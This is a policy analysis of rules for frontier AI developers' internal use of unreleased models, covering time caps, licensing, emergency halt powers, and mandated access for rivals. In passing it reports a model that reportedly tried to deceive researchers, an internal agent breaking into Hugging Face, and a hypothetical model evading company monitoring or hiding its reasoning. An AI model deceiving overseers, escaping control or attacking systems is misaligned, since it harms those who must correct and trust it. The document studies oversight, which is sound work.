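Safety advocates object that deadlines rush testing. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* cites an Axios report that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were still looking for ways to contain unreleased models, and that some people thought development should stop. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model reportedly tried to deceive researchers. A law requiring release on day 90 could have forced OpenAI to sell that model or rush a fix.

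A developer that can't safely release a model by the deadline can stop using it internally instead. Patel argues that a model whose alignment and monitoring are too weak for public release is far more dangerous when it builds its successor in the developer's data centre. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) calls for testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, which means much of the testing should be finished well before the deadline.

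Patel's argument works well for a model that might pursue its own goals, but it's weaker for misuse. A model that obeys its users could help a stranger build a bioweapon, yet be much less dangerous if only a few vetted employees can use it. Patel replies that if monitors are too weak to catch a model helping with bioweapons, they can't be trusted to catch rogue agents in the data centre either. But a filter that screens customers' requests can fail even when the developer watches its own research agents closely. The law could allow for this by accepting a public version with safeguards in the dangerous fields, as Patel would.

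The option to stop doesn't remove all the pressure either. A company loses a lot by giving up its best model, and might persuade itself on day 89 that the model was ready. Counting only days of use, and not days spent on safety tests alone, would help. A developer that found a problem on day 40 could then suspend ordinary use, fix the model and resume with 50 days left. This would also satisfy another criterion from Fist and colleagues, that a policy shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious developers.

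A developer ordered to stop using a model would still have its weights, which someone could steal. The developer would also need to run the model for safety work, so the order would depend on the same disputed exemption as a research ban. The AI Futures essay accepts that a model too dangerous for either internal or public use might be too dangerous to train at all.

Competition with China gives some security advocates another reason to oppose fast release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. It concludes that longer release delays would probably preserve the American lead, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from. A cap that forced an earlier release would give up some of that advantage. A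 release-before-research rule lets a developer hold a model back if it doesn't use the model for research, but this restriction can slow the developer's own progress. *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee, expresses concern that fear of self-improving AI will lead to policies that "pathologize" an established practice, though it supports laws that keep humans in control of AI development. That objection applies more to a complete ban on research use than to a cap with a safety exemption.

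### Closing the loopholes

A developer could try to restart the clock by renaming a checkpoint. Version numbers are also a poor guide, since Hyperdimensional expected that companies might not change them each time a model improved. The law could instead tie the time limit to the model's weights. A renamed or lightly retrained model would inherit the days its parent had already used, and only a model that beat its parent by a set margin on chosen tests would get a new clock. The regulator would have to choose those tests and be able to run them itself. Even then, a developer might earn a new clock every few weeks through real improvements, so the law might also need to limit how far the developer's best internal model can get ahead of its best public one.

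If the time limit started when training ended, a company could delay it by prolonging training. Starting the limit at first use closes this loophole, provided that "use" includes producing training data. Otherwise, a company could have an unreleased model generate training data for its successor while claiming that no employee was using it.

A weakened public version is harder to detect. A developer might shorten the time the model spends on each answer, withhold tools or add broad refusals, while its staff used the full system. Inspectors could buy ordinary accounts and compare the public and internal models on the same tasks. They would need to test the fields that matter most for the rule, including AI research, and allow only the restrictions the developer had declared. The small analog models that *Position* proposes could support safety research, but letting them satisfy the time limit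 would leave the main gap between internal and public access.

### The comparison with software flaws

Computer security has long used deadlines of this kind. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, and can add a 14-day grace period when a fix is almost ready. The CERT Coordination Center, a US body that handles reports of software flaws, normally allows 45 days. Without a deadline, a company might leave its customers exposed indefinitely. According to a letter quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, AI research has fewer settled customs of this kind than computer security, which has clear norms for disclosing flaws.

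Project Zero can carry out its threat because it already has the information. An AI regulator usually wouldn't have the developer's weights, so it couldn't release the model itself. It would need fines, court orders or control over the developer's computing power to enforce a deadline.

The two deadlines also differ in what gets released. Publishing a flaw helps attackers for a while, but it also helps users protect themselves, and a patch can remove the flaw. Mcmurchie (2026) argues in *You can't patch yesterday's AI* that later safety improvements may not undo the spread of dangerous capabilities. This problem is most serious when the weights are public. With API access, the developer can withdraw the model or strengthen its safeguards, but can't take back what users have already learned or copied from the model's answers.

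A cap on internal use doesn't have to end in a forced release, because an AI developer that misses its deadline can stop using the model. A software maker has no similar way to gain time when it needs to fix a flaw, because the flaw is already on its customers' machines.

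## How to license internal use

A licence would require a developer to get permission before using a new model internally, whereas a cap on internal-only use lets the developer start at once. Laws in California, New York and the European Union cover some internal use, but none of them requires permission first. The most detailed bill in Congress would give the government a much narrower power than licensing, allowing it to halt internal use in an emergency.

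### What a condition can require

The strictest condition is a licence that a regulator can refuse, and the developer must show that a use is safe enough before it starts. Registration is far weaker, even when it is worded like a licence. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would forbid a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current filing at the Department of Commerce. But the filing only has to identify the company, its offices, its owners and its contacts, and the bill gives officials no grounds for rejecting it over safety.

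A law can also require evaluations before internal use but let the company decide whether to proceed. Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, large developers must review their risk assessments when they decide whether to use a model "extensively internally". A developer that follows its own published framework could still go ahead after seeing worrying results.

Other conditions limit who may use a model and for what. The fullest set is in the Apollo Research primer by Stix and colleagues, which recommends that developers test a model for scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, before staff use it. Written policies would set out who gets access, with tiers based on need and possibly on security clearance. A new oversight board and a new technical team would supervise internal use and enforce the policies. Companies and governments would also agree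 on emergency plans in case the other measures failed. The primer borrows from the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, which often restrict access and use inside the organisation that holds them.

Stix and colleagues addressed this advice to companies, and suggested that governments might offer energy and better security in return for information. A legislator would have to turn the advice into legal duties. Access tiers and test results would be fairly easy to require, because they leave records that an inspector can check. The oversight board would be harder, because if the company appoints its members, the board can approve whatever the company wants.

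Unlike all of these, an emergency power lets the developer start without permission, and the government has to find out about a danger and prove it in time to stop the use.

### Laws already passed

The EU's AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which the Act defines to include supplying a system for the company's "own use". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) takes this to cover internal deployment in the EU. The duties on general-purpose models are harder to apply to internal use, because that part of the Act mentions only placing a model on the market. Kwon and Casper rely on Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff normally use a model through a system with tools and access to company infrastructure, so most internal models would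 count as placed on the market.

That reading is untested, and recitals help interpret an EU law but don't create duties. The Act also exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think a developer using AI to speed up its next commercial model couldn't claim this exemption.

The Act's voluntary Code of Practice requires developers who sign it to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But it requires a detailed report on a model only if the developer places that model on the market. For internal models, Kwon and Casper expect officials to get mainly the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents. This expectation is in tension with their argument from Recital 97, because if an internal model counts as placed on the market, its developer should owe the full report too.

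California and New York cover internal use more explicitly. Both define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so developers must publish transparency reports only when they release a model externally. For internal use, large developers must separately explain how they assess catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and send regulators a confidential summary every quarter. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York also requires large developers to register every two years. California protects whistleblowers whose job is to manage these risks.

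In their 2025 review of more than 20 legal texts, Stix and colleagues found that "deploy" could often be read to include internal use. These newer definitions exclude that reading, so a drafter who wants to cover internal use now has to mention it explicitly.

These are all duties to assess and report. Kwon and Casper do not describe any power in the EU, California or New York to halt internal use.

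### Bills and drafts

The FRONTIER Act would create such a power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

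- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

An order could apply to particular people or purposes. The Secretary could, for example, let engineers keep using a model to fix bugs but forbid them to train another model with it.

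The Secretary could issue a provisional order before making the formal finding, and it would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing and would get a decision within 30 days of asking, with the burden of proof on the Secretary. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. Courts could not review the provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. A developer could therefore lose a model for about six weeks on the Secretary's decision alone. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could mean ten years in prison.

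The bill's reporting duties are broader than this power. Large developers would send Commerce a summary of internal-use risks every three months, or on another agreed schedule. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation. It would get unredacted records, assess internal use as well as released models, and report at least every six months. It would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

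The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors but hadn't left committee (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Lori Trahan, the lead Democratic sponsor, was rewriting it to add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models, according to a Politico report relayed by Lau, Frame and colleagues (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Obernolte, her Republican co-author, hadn't agreed to the changes. The new text had not been published as of 29 November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

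Anthropic has been circulating a rival draft, which reporters have described but nobody has published. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the draft uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, which is a shorter list than the FRONTIER Act's. If outside evaluators found an imminent risk, they would report it to Commerce within 72 hours. Commerce would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

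CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* also reports that the draft would bar every other federal body from suspending development, deployment or internal use. That wording suggests the judge's order could cover internal use, though the draft's text would be needed to confirm this. Anthropic has a direct interest in this clause because Washington forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The requirement for a court order is probably one reason. It protects developers from hostile or mistaken officials, but it also lets a dangerous model keep running until Commerce persuades a judge.

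The Senate draft may not cover internal use. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that negotiators wanted a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Under the reported terms, the government could also block the release of models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge that decision in court. These terms mention only release, and the negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

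Two other bills in Congress differ widely in scope. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to third parties. The sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill probably wouldn't have covered the incident that prompted it, because the agent was running on an unreleased model in an internal test.

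The table lists reporting duties separately from powers to stop. The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA) dates from September 2025. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Text | Duty to report on internal use | Power to stop internal use | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
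| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Safety framework and serious incidents; perhaps full model reports | None that Kwon and Casper describe | Duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Quarterly summaries and incidents | None that Kwon and Casper describe | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Quarterly summaries, incidents and company registration | None that Kwon and Casper describe | Signed, in force from January 2027 |
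| AIREA | Code, training data and weights on request | None, as its ban covers only outside release | Bill, not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Quarterly summaries, incidents and outside verification | Emergency order from the Commerce Secretary | House bill in committee, under revision |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Unknown | None reported | No published text by mid-September |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators report imminent risks | Probably, through a federal judge | Private draft |
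| AI Kill Switch Act | None for unreleased models | None for unreleased models | House bill in committee |

The FRONTIER Act could block a state from creating its own licence. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new approval requirements in connection with developing a model, if those requirements concern catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California and New York laws among the laws this provision targets. Trahan's November outline would instead let stricter state laws stand.

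### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper compared the EU and state laws with AIREA and found three shared weaknesses, one of which is unclear scope. Neither California nor New York defines "extensive" internal use, so a company can't tell whether the word refers to the number of users, the length of time or how much it relies on the results. AIREA has a larger gap because, although it would require developers to hand over code, data and weights on request, its only sanction is a ban on releasing the model, which wouldn't deter a company that never planned to release it.

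Another weakness is that compliance is tied to a fixed point in time. A company might assess a model in January, then fine-tune it daily and connect it to new tools throughout February. By March it could be a much more capable system, even though no single change was big enough to trigger a new disclosure under the company's own criteria. The EU's Code requires an update after a material change, but there too the developer judges what is material.

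The remaining gap is that outsiders can't observe an internal model as they can a public one. Regulators may have the power to demand documents but not know there is anything to ask for. California and New York get summaries without the underlying test data and have no independent way to check them.

The FRONTIER Act came six months after this analysis and fixes some of these problems. It asks developers how they decide whether to use a model internally at all, not only whether to use it "extensively". Its verifiers could see the original records, at least at the largest companies. But it defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model "is deployed", and deployment means access for third parties. A developer could therefore heavily retrain an internal model without this counting as a substantial modification. The registry would also list companies, not their models.

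### A licence clause tested on one case

Suppose a company has a new coding model that no customer can use. Fifty of its staff, all in California, use it to write and run the code that trains the model's successor. The company is above every size threshold and has found nothing alarming in its tests.

None of the laws and bills in the table would require the company to ask permission. SB 53 might not count use by 50 people in a company of thousands as extensive, though the quarterly summary should cover the risk. The EU's rules probably wouldn't apply to a system that nobody uses in the EU. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier could examine the project, but the Secretary couldn't stop it without evidence of an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic's draft sets a similar test.

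Suppose the verifier finds that the model has been evading the company's monitoring. If the Secretary could connect this to a possible disaster above the damage threshold, an order could follow. It would normally extend to later models trained "in substantial part, on the outputs, weights, or internal representations" of the coding model. But if the coding model wrote the successor's training software and none of its training data, the company could argue that the order doesn't cover the successor. It could make the same argument about a successor that was already half trained when the order arrived. An order against using the coding model for any training work would prevent the first of these arguments.

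A licence clause for this case could read:

A covered developer must hold a licence before its staff or AI agents use an unreleased frontier model to design, train or select another model. The licence states the permitted purposes, the systems the model may reach, and how many users and how much computing power are allowed. The developer must apply again before it exceeds these limits, or when further training improves the model by a set margin. If the regulator does not decide within 21 days, the developer may begin on the terms it proposed, but the regulator may still suspend the use. Safety testing in an isolated environment needs no licence.

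The 50 engineers would need a licence because of what they do with the model, whatever the size of the company. Using it to write its successor's training code would require one, even if none of the model's output became training data. The licence would limit computing power as well as users, because 50 people can run a very large number of AI agents. If the company later wanted the model to choose which experiments to run, it would have to apply again.

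Because the licence would apply only to "unreleased" models, a company could avoid needing one by releasing the model, which would also help the public. As with a time limit, access for a few partners shouldn't count as release. The law would also need to cover the versions without safeguards that staff often use. Otherwise, a company could release a restricted version and use the unrestricted one internally without a licence.

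The clause would still be hard to apply in borderline cases. An engineer might use the model to improve a software library that the training team also uses, without thinking of this as AI research. As with a time limit on research use, inspectors would do better to check what the model can access than what the engineer intends. A licence gives outsiders access to the model only if one of its conditions requires it.

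### Objections to licensing

Regulators may not understand the models well enough to judge an application. Kwon and Casper accept that meaningful review needs secure facilities and expert staff, but note that other fields have managed this. American nuclear plants, for example, have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. The FRONTIER Act would rely on private verifiers instead, which could bring in expertise faster. It would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless an injured victim, or the family of someone who died, could prove wilful misconduct. That might draw more firms into the work, but it would remove a strong reason to be careful, leaving the loss of their licence as the main sanction.

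Delay is a more serious objection to a licence than to an emergency power, because a licence makes every project wait, including the harmless ones. If Anthropic had applied for a licence on 24 February, when it opened Claude Mythos Preview to staff, the 21-day limit could have held up research use until 17 March. Automatic approval at the deadline stops the delay from growing, but an overloaded regulator would then approve applications without reviewing them. Automatic refusal would punish developers for the regulator's lack of staff. The clause provides for automatic approval with a power to suspend, which seems the better choice while regulators are new and models change every few weeks.

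Licensing can also protect the companies that already lead. A start-up has to spread the cost of tests and lawyers over less revenue, and a slow decision could keep it behind rivals that already hold licences. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, warned in March that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge." High thresholds would partly address these concerns. Anthropic's June framework, which its draft builds on, would cover only developers that build very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A licence for internal use would also burden the leaders more than most rules do, because they have the most valuable unreleased models.

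However, high thresholds also leave a gap. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds for computing power and money but never lower them. If better methods made a dangerous model cheap to train, a small company could build one and use it internally without being covered by the law.

"Internal use" is hard to define cleanly in law. Kwon and Casper compare two approaches. A law can define it by how the company uses the model, such as whether it relies on the model's work or gives it access to sensitive systems. This fits the risk well but depends on what the company reports. A law can also set a fixed limit, such as the total computing power the company has used to run the model, which is easier to verify but may catch harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. A law could combine the two by requiring developers to notify the regulator when they pass the computing limit, with the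 need for a licence then depending on how they use the model.

Unlicensed use is hard to detect under either approach, because a company that never applies gives the regulator nothing to examine. Kwon and Casper therefore consider whistleblower protection essential, and suggest personal liability for executives who knowingly misdescribe their internal systems. California's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose work involves critical safety risks, so they might not cover most of the 50 engineers in the example, who would be the first to know that the company was using the model without a licence.

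A legislature that wants the power to block a model's release should extend that power to the model's internal use. Otherwise, a developer that is refused permission to release a model could keep it for its staff and have months of exclusive access. The Senate draft, as reported, would allow this. Some critics of regulation would rather control only release, because strangers can't use an internal model to help them make a weapon.

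## How to give rival developers access

Unlike a licence, a 2026 proposal called internal model transparency would give a developer's competitors access to its new models. Once a company began using a model internally, it would also have to serve that model to researchers at other AI developers. Despite its name, the proposal would require access, not disclosure. The developer would keep the weights, and the public would get nothing. The proposal has no legal text, and its author calls it a rough idea.

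### How sharing changes the race

The proposal starts from the premise that developers want to automate AI research because the company with the best coding model can use it to build better models in every other field. A competitor that declines to automate its research therefore falls behind in every field. In the proposal's example, Google DeepMind leads in scientific research and Anthropic leads in coding. Anthropic could then use its coding model to build a scientific model that beats DeepMind's.

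Suppose the quality of a company's next scientific model equals the strength of its coding model multiplied by the value of its scientific data. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that Anthropic has a coding model of strength 3 and data of value 1, while DeepMind has a coding model of strength 2 and data of value 1.4.

| Situation | Anthropic's scientific model | DeepMind's scientific model |
|---|---|---|
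| Each uses its own coding model | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Both use Anthropic's coding model | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Anthropic improves its coding model to 4 and shares it | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Anthropic improves its data to 1.5 instead | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Without sharing, Anthropic wins narrowly despite its worse data. With sharing, DeepMind wins because it gets Anthropic's coding model and doesn't share its own data. Anthropic can recover by spending the money on data, but not by improving the coding model, since DeepMind stays 1.4 times ahead however good that model becomes.

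Each company would therefore prefer to let a rival pay to develop the best coding model and spend its own budget on something it doesn't have to share. According to the proposal, every developer would then invest less in coding models, which would slow AI progress without a mandate.

That prediction is shaky, because customers also pay for coding models. A developer that stopped improving its coding model would lose sales even if it no longer fell behind in research. The proposal acknowledges that it weakens only one of the motives for automating AI research. The arithmetic also assumes that Anthropic's coding model helps DeepMind as much as it helps Anthropic. But a model trained on a company's own code, as Google's internal coding assistant was, would help outsiders less.

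Giving rival developers access could also improve safety. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were led by a model that OpenAI kept for internal research. If safety teams at Anthropic or DeepMind had been able to use that model, they might have found problems that OpenAI missed.

### Refusals to serve competitors

Developers currently restrict rivals' access even to models already on sale. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API, which almost any other company could pay to use. It did so because OpenAI staff were using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, shortly before the launch of GPT-5.

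A year later OpenAI itself decided to stop supplying Cursor, a coding tool that offered models from several developers. Cursor had been a customer for nearly four years when Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, bought it. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced on 28 August that Cursor would lose access on 12 November and get no new models in the meantime. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated them.

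OpenAI did not go through with the cut-off. It extended the deadline and announced a new agreement on 2 December (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The tool, now named Grok Build, offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, under stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. A contract can apparently settle some of the distrust between rivals. But this one covers models that OpenAI already sells, for developers who use Grok Build, and the announcement does not give SpaceX's researchers any model that OpenAI has kept to itself.

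Safeguards can also keep rivals out. Anthropic's terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and with Fable 5 it added technical limits on requests about building frontier language models. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know* quotes the system card's claim that the limits avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms." Internal model transparency would require Anthropic to help its competitors build frontier models. Competition law forces companies to supply their rivals only in limited circumstances, so this duty would probably need a new statute.

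### Which companies qualify

The proposal doesn't specify which developers would get access. If the law named today's leading developers, it would protect them from newcomers. Covering anyone who does AI research would amount to a public release, since a company could qualify by hiring two engineers. A minimum level of computing power or research spending is easier to defend, but it would exclude start-ups, which have the least chance of building a comparable model themselves.

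A law could also require reciprocity, so that a company gets access to its rivals' internal models only if it offers access to its own. The leading company would oppose this rule, because it would have to share its best research tool in return for models weaker than the one it already has.

The law also has to deal with recipients that break the terms. If the developer could exclude any company it distrusted, it could exclude the competitor that most threatened its business. A regulator should decide whether to exclude a recipient, based on evidence of a breach, and the law should specify what happens while the case is pending. OpenAI and SpaceX took 96 days from the cancellation notice to reach a new agreement. Cursor's customers kept the existing models in the meantime because OpenAI chose to give the longest notice period in its contract and then extended the deadline.

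### Detecting a weakened version

A developer could serve its rivals a worse model than the one its own staff use. The hidden limits that Anthropic first planned for Fable 5 show how hard this would be to detect. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback* quotes the methods listed in the system card: altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran (with "steering vectors"), or adding a small amount of extra training.

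Anthropic expected these limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share would be higher for a rival developer, whose requests would be concentrated in the restricted field. The researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, and critics feared that it would spoil academic tests of the model. Anthropic then told Fortune (2026) that it would make the limits visible. Rivals can complain about a limit they can see, but it still restricts them, so an access law would have to forbid such limits for qualifying companies.

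An inspector would have to compare the results both groups get, using a rival's ordinary account so that the developer couldn't recognise the test. Checking that both groups use the same weights wouldn't be enough, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, and changing a prompt doesn't change the weights.

Such a comparison can require hundreds of tasks. Suppose a developer kept a model like Model 2 for its staff and secretly served rivals one like Mythos Preview, whose success rate on Anthropic's own research tasks was eight percentage points lower. An inspector who gave each version a separate set of tasks would need about 590 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Giving both versions the same tasks would usually reduce that number. But if the developer weakened the model's answers to only one kind of request, the inspector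 would need hundreds of tasks of that kind.

### Price and capacity

A developer could also obey the rule but charge too much. Requiring it to charge rivals what it charges its own researchers wouldn't help, because the company pays the internal price to itself. It could set that price very high and demand the same from everyone else. A regulator would have to set the price based on costs. It would have little data for comparison, since OpenAI and SpaceX did not disclose the financial terms of their agreement, as The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) notes.

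The costs that rivals must cover determine how strongly the rule discourages investment. If rivals pay only for the chips and electricity that serve their requests, the developer bears the whole cost of training and has the most reason to let someone else build the next coding model. If rivals also pay a share of the training costs, the developer has more incentive to build it. A legislature would choose the lower price if it wants to slow AI research, but could accept the higher one if it only wants to stop a single company from getting too far ahead.

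Rate limits are harder to fix, because computing power is scarce. If five rivals could each use the model as much as the developer's own researchers do, the developer would need six times the capacity for that model, and it couldn't use the chips serving rivals for its own experiments. A law could cap each rival's use at, say, a tenth of the developer's own. The developer would then need only 50% more capacity, but its researchers could still run ten times as many AI agents as each rival could. Rivals could run the model on their own chips only if they had its weights.

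### Checking compliance at home and abroad

The proposal argues that the government would have little to verify. A regulator would only need to check that a model widely available inside the company is also available to its rivals, without judging whether the model is safe or monitoring data centres.

The word "widely" would exempt a model that only a small team uses, so the duty should begin when anyone first uses the model for research. This would be much harder to enforce, because the regulator would have to establish that nobody in the company is using a better model. It would need a register of internal models, access logs and protection for employees who report hidden models. According to the proposal itself, the US government lacks the technical capacity to enforce rules on internal models.

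A purely American law would also let Chinese developers keep automating their research while American companies gave up some of their lead. The proposal would extend the rule to China through an agreement, in the expectation that China would accept because sharing helps whoever is behind. Each country would check that its developers could use the other's internal models.

Again, this check would detect only the withholding of models that a Chinese company admits to having. American inspectors would have even less chance of finding a hidden model in Shanghai than in San Francisco. If Chinese models are half a year behind, as ChinaTalk estimates, the United States would also get weaker models than it gave. The US government, which put export controls on Fable in June, would have to let Chinese developers use American models that nobody else outside the industry could use. An agreement on these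 terms looks unlikely unless it also limits the pace of research in both countries.

### Review by rivals before release

Musk wants rivals to have access for a different purpose, which is to review each other's models before release. In a July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, he proposed that leading AI companies get a week or two for this review and hold a call every few weeks about safety and security. The government would step in only if a company flagged a problem that the developer wasn't addressing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, reports Musk's reasoning that "competitors can keep each other honest" and that officials who don't build frontier models would struggle to judge them.

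Giving rival developers access to unreleased models would be new. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but they do not share such models, and xAI isn't a member.

A week or two is short, but not much shorter than the nine to 12 days of outside testing that some earlier models appear to have had before release. The bigger weakness is that reviewers would see a model only when its developer was about to release it, perhaps after months of internal use. They would never see a model that the developer kept for itself, and they would not have seen the model behind the Hugging Face attack.

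Rivals have the expertise to find faults and a commercial reason to report them. They also have a reason to exaggerate, since an alarm could delay a competitor's launch. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a proposal for much broader openness, adds that companies would remain biased against rules that bind the whole industry. A reviewer might therefore report a fault found only in one rival's model but not a dangerous practice that every company follows.

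### Publishing the research itself

That plan is part of *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The forecasting group published it in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises its aims as slower research, more transparency, and power spread across more companies and countries.

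Under the plan's "total research transparency", developers would train models and run experiments only in special data centres that both governments monitor. The weights, some of the training data and a few other sensitive details would stay secret. Almost everything else, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning, would go into a database that anyone could request material from. Whatever left the data centre would also go into a free public archive. Anyone could buy computing power in these centres and experiment on models still in training, with the same access as the company's researchers.

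The plan would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second to prevent theft of the weights, and would auction the available capacity. Sending out a terabyte at that speed would take more than 11 days, and the public archive would hold a copy of everything a thief sent.

Publishing the methods reduces the incentive to race more than sharing the finished model does. Internal model transparency would let a rival use a model without learning how to build it, so a secret training method would still be worth having. The plan gives the example of "neuralese", a hypothetical form of AI reasoning that people couldn't read. Companies might research it despite the danger because they fear a competitor will develop it first. If everyone could see and copy the research immediately, companies would have little to gain from doing it.

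The drawback is that secret projects could copy the methods too. The plan compares its proposal with two stricter ones. Its authors, who say they are not security experts, guess very roughly that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency. They guess 47% if researchers worked inside a secure boundary and only redacted reports came out, because people would still remember ideas when they went home, and 14% if researchers could neither leave nor communicate with the outside. If those guesses are roughly right, ordinary secrecy protects much less than companies hope. The authors prefer openness because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects.

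They also expect leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose it. If companies had to publish every result, they might avoid research that could embarrass them, such as tests for bad behaviour. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR staff member supports developing a more limited system based on outside auditors, but warns that anything less than full transparency would make it harder to know whether AI systems deserve trust.

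| | Internal model transparency | Musk's peer review | Total research transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Researchers at qualifying rivals | Leading AI companies | Anyone |
| To what | The internal model, through an API | A model awaiting release | Most research, and experiments on models in training |
| When | From the start of internal use | A week or two before release | During development |
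| Who enforces it | A regulator | The companies, with government as a last resort | The US and Chinese governments, helped by public scrutiny |

### Whether sharing speeds everyone up

Safety advocates can object that giving trailing companies the best research tools will speed them up. The proposal for internal model transparency accepts that this is likely in the short term. In the example with two companies, sharing raises the combined quality of their scientific models by 24%, from 5.8 to 7.2. The companies would cancel out this gain only if they cut investment enough to make the shared coding model about a fifth weaker than it would otherwise have been. A cut that large seems doubtful because paying customers demand better coding models.

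*Beware delaying public deployment* suggests blocking the use of public models for frontier AI research to reduce a similar danger from public release. That isn't an option here, because the purpose of giving rivals access is to let them use the models for research.

Sharing could also make a slowdown harder to arrange. A few leading companies can reach an agreement more easily than many, and a company with a six-month lead can use some of that time for safety work without falling behind. But a company has less to gain from breaking an agreement if it must immediately share any model it builds. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the agreement already exists.

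AI 2040 avoids part of this problem by combining openness with direct limits on the pace of research. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, lists buying time as the first principle and total research transparency as the second. A national law could similarly combine rival access with a waiting period. No company, including the developer, could use the new model for AI research until the period ended, when all qualifying companies could start on the same day. Without such a limit, requiring access for rivals is a reasonable way to stop one company from dominating, but it is poorly suited to slowing AI development.

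### Trade secrets and antitrust

The developer would lose some secrets even if it kept its weights and methods private. Rivals would see its next product months early, could work out its priorities from what the model does well, and could train their own models on the model's answers (distillation).

The rival would risk more, because to get help with its training system, DeepMind, for example, would have to send its code and plans to Anthropic's servers. Anthropic could promise not to keep them, but it would still have to look at the requests to monitor how people use a dangerous model. Many companies might decline access on these terms, in which case the rule would change little. An independent host could run the model and monitor requests without showing them to the developer, but it would need a copy of the weights and very good security.

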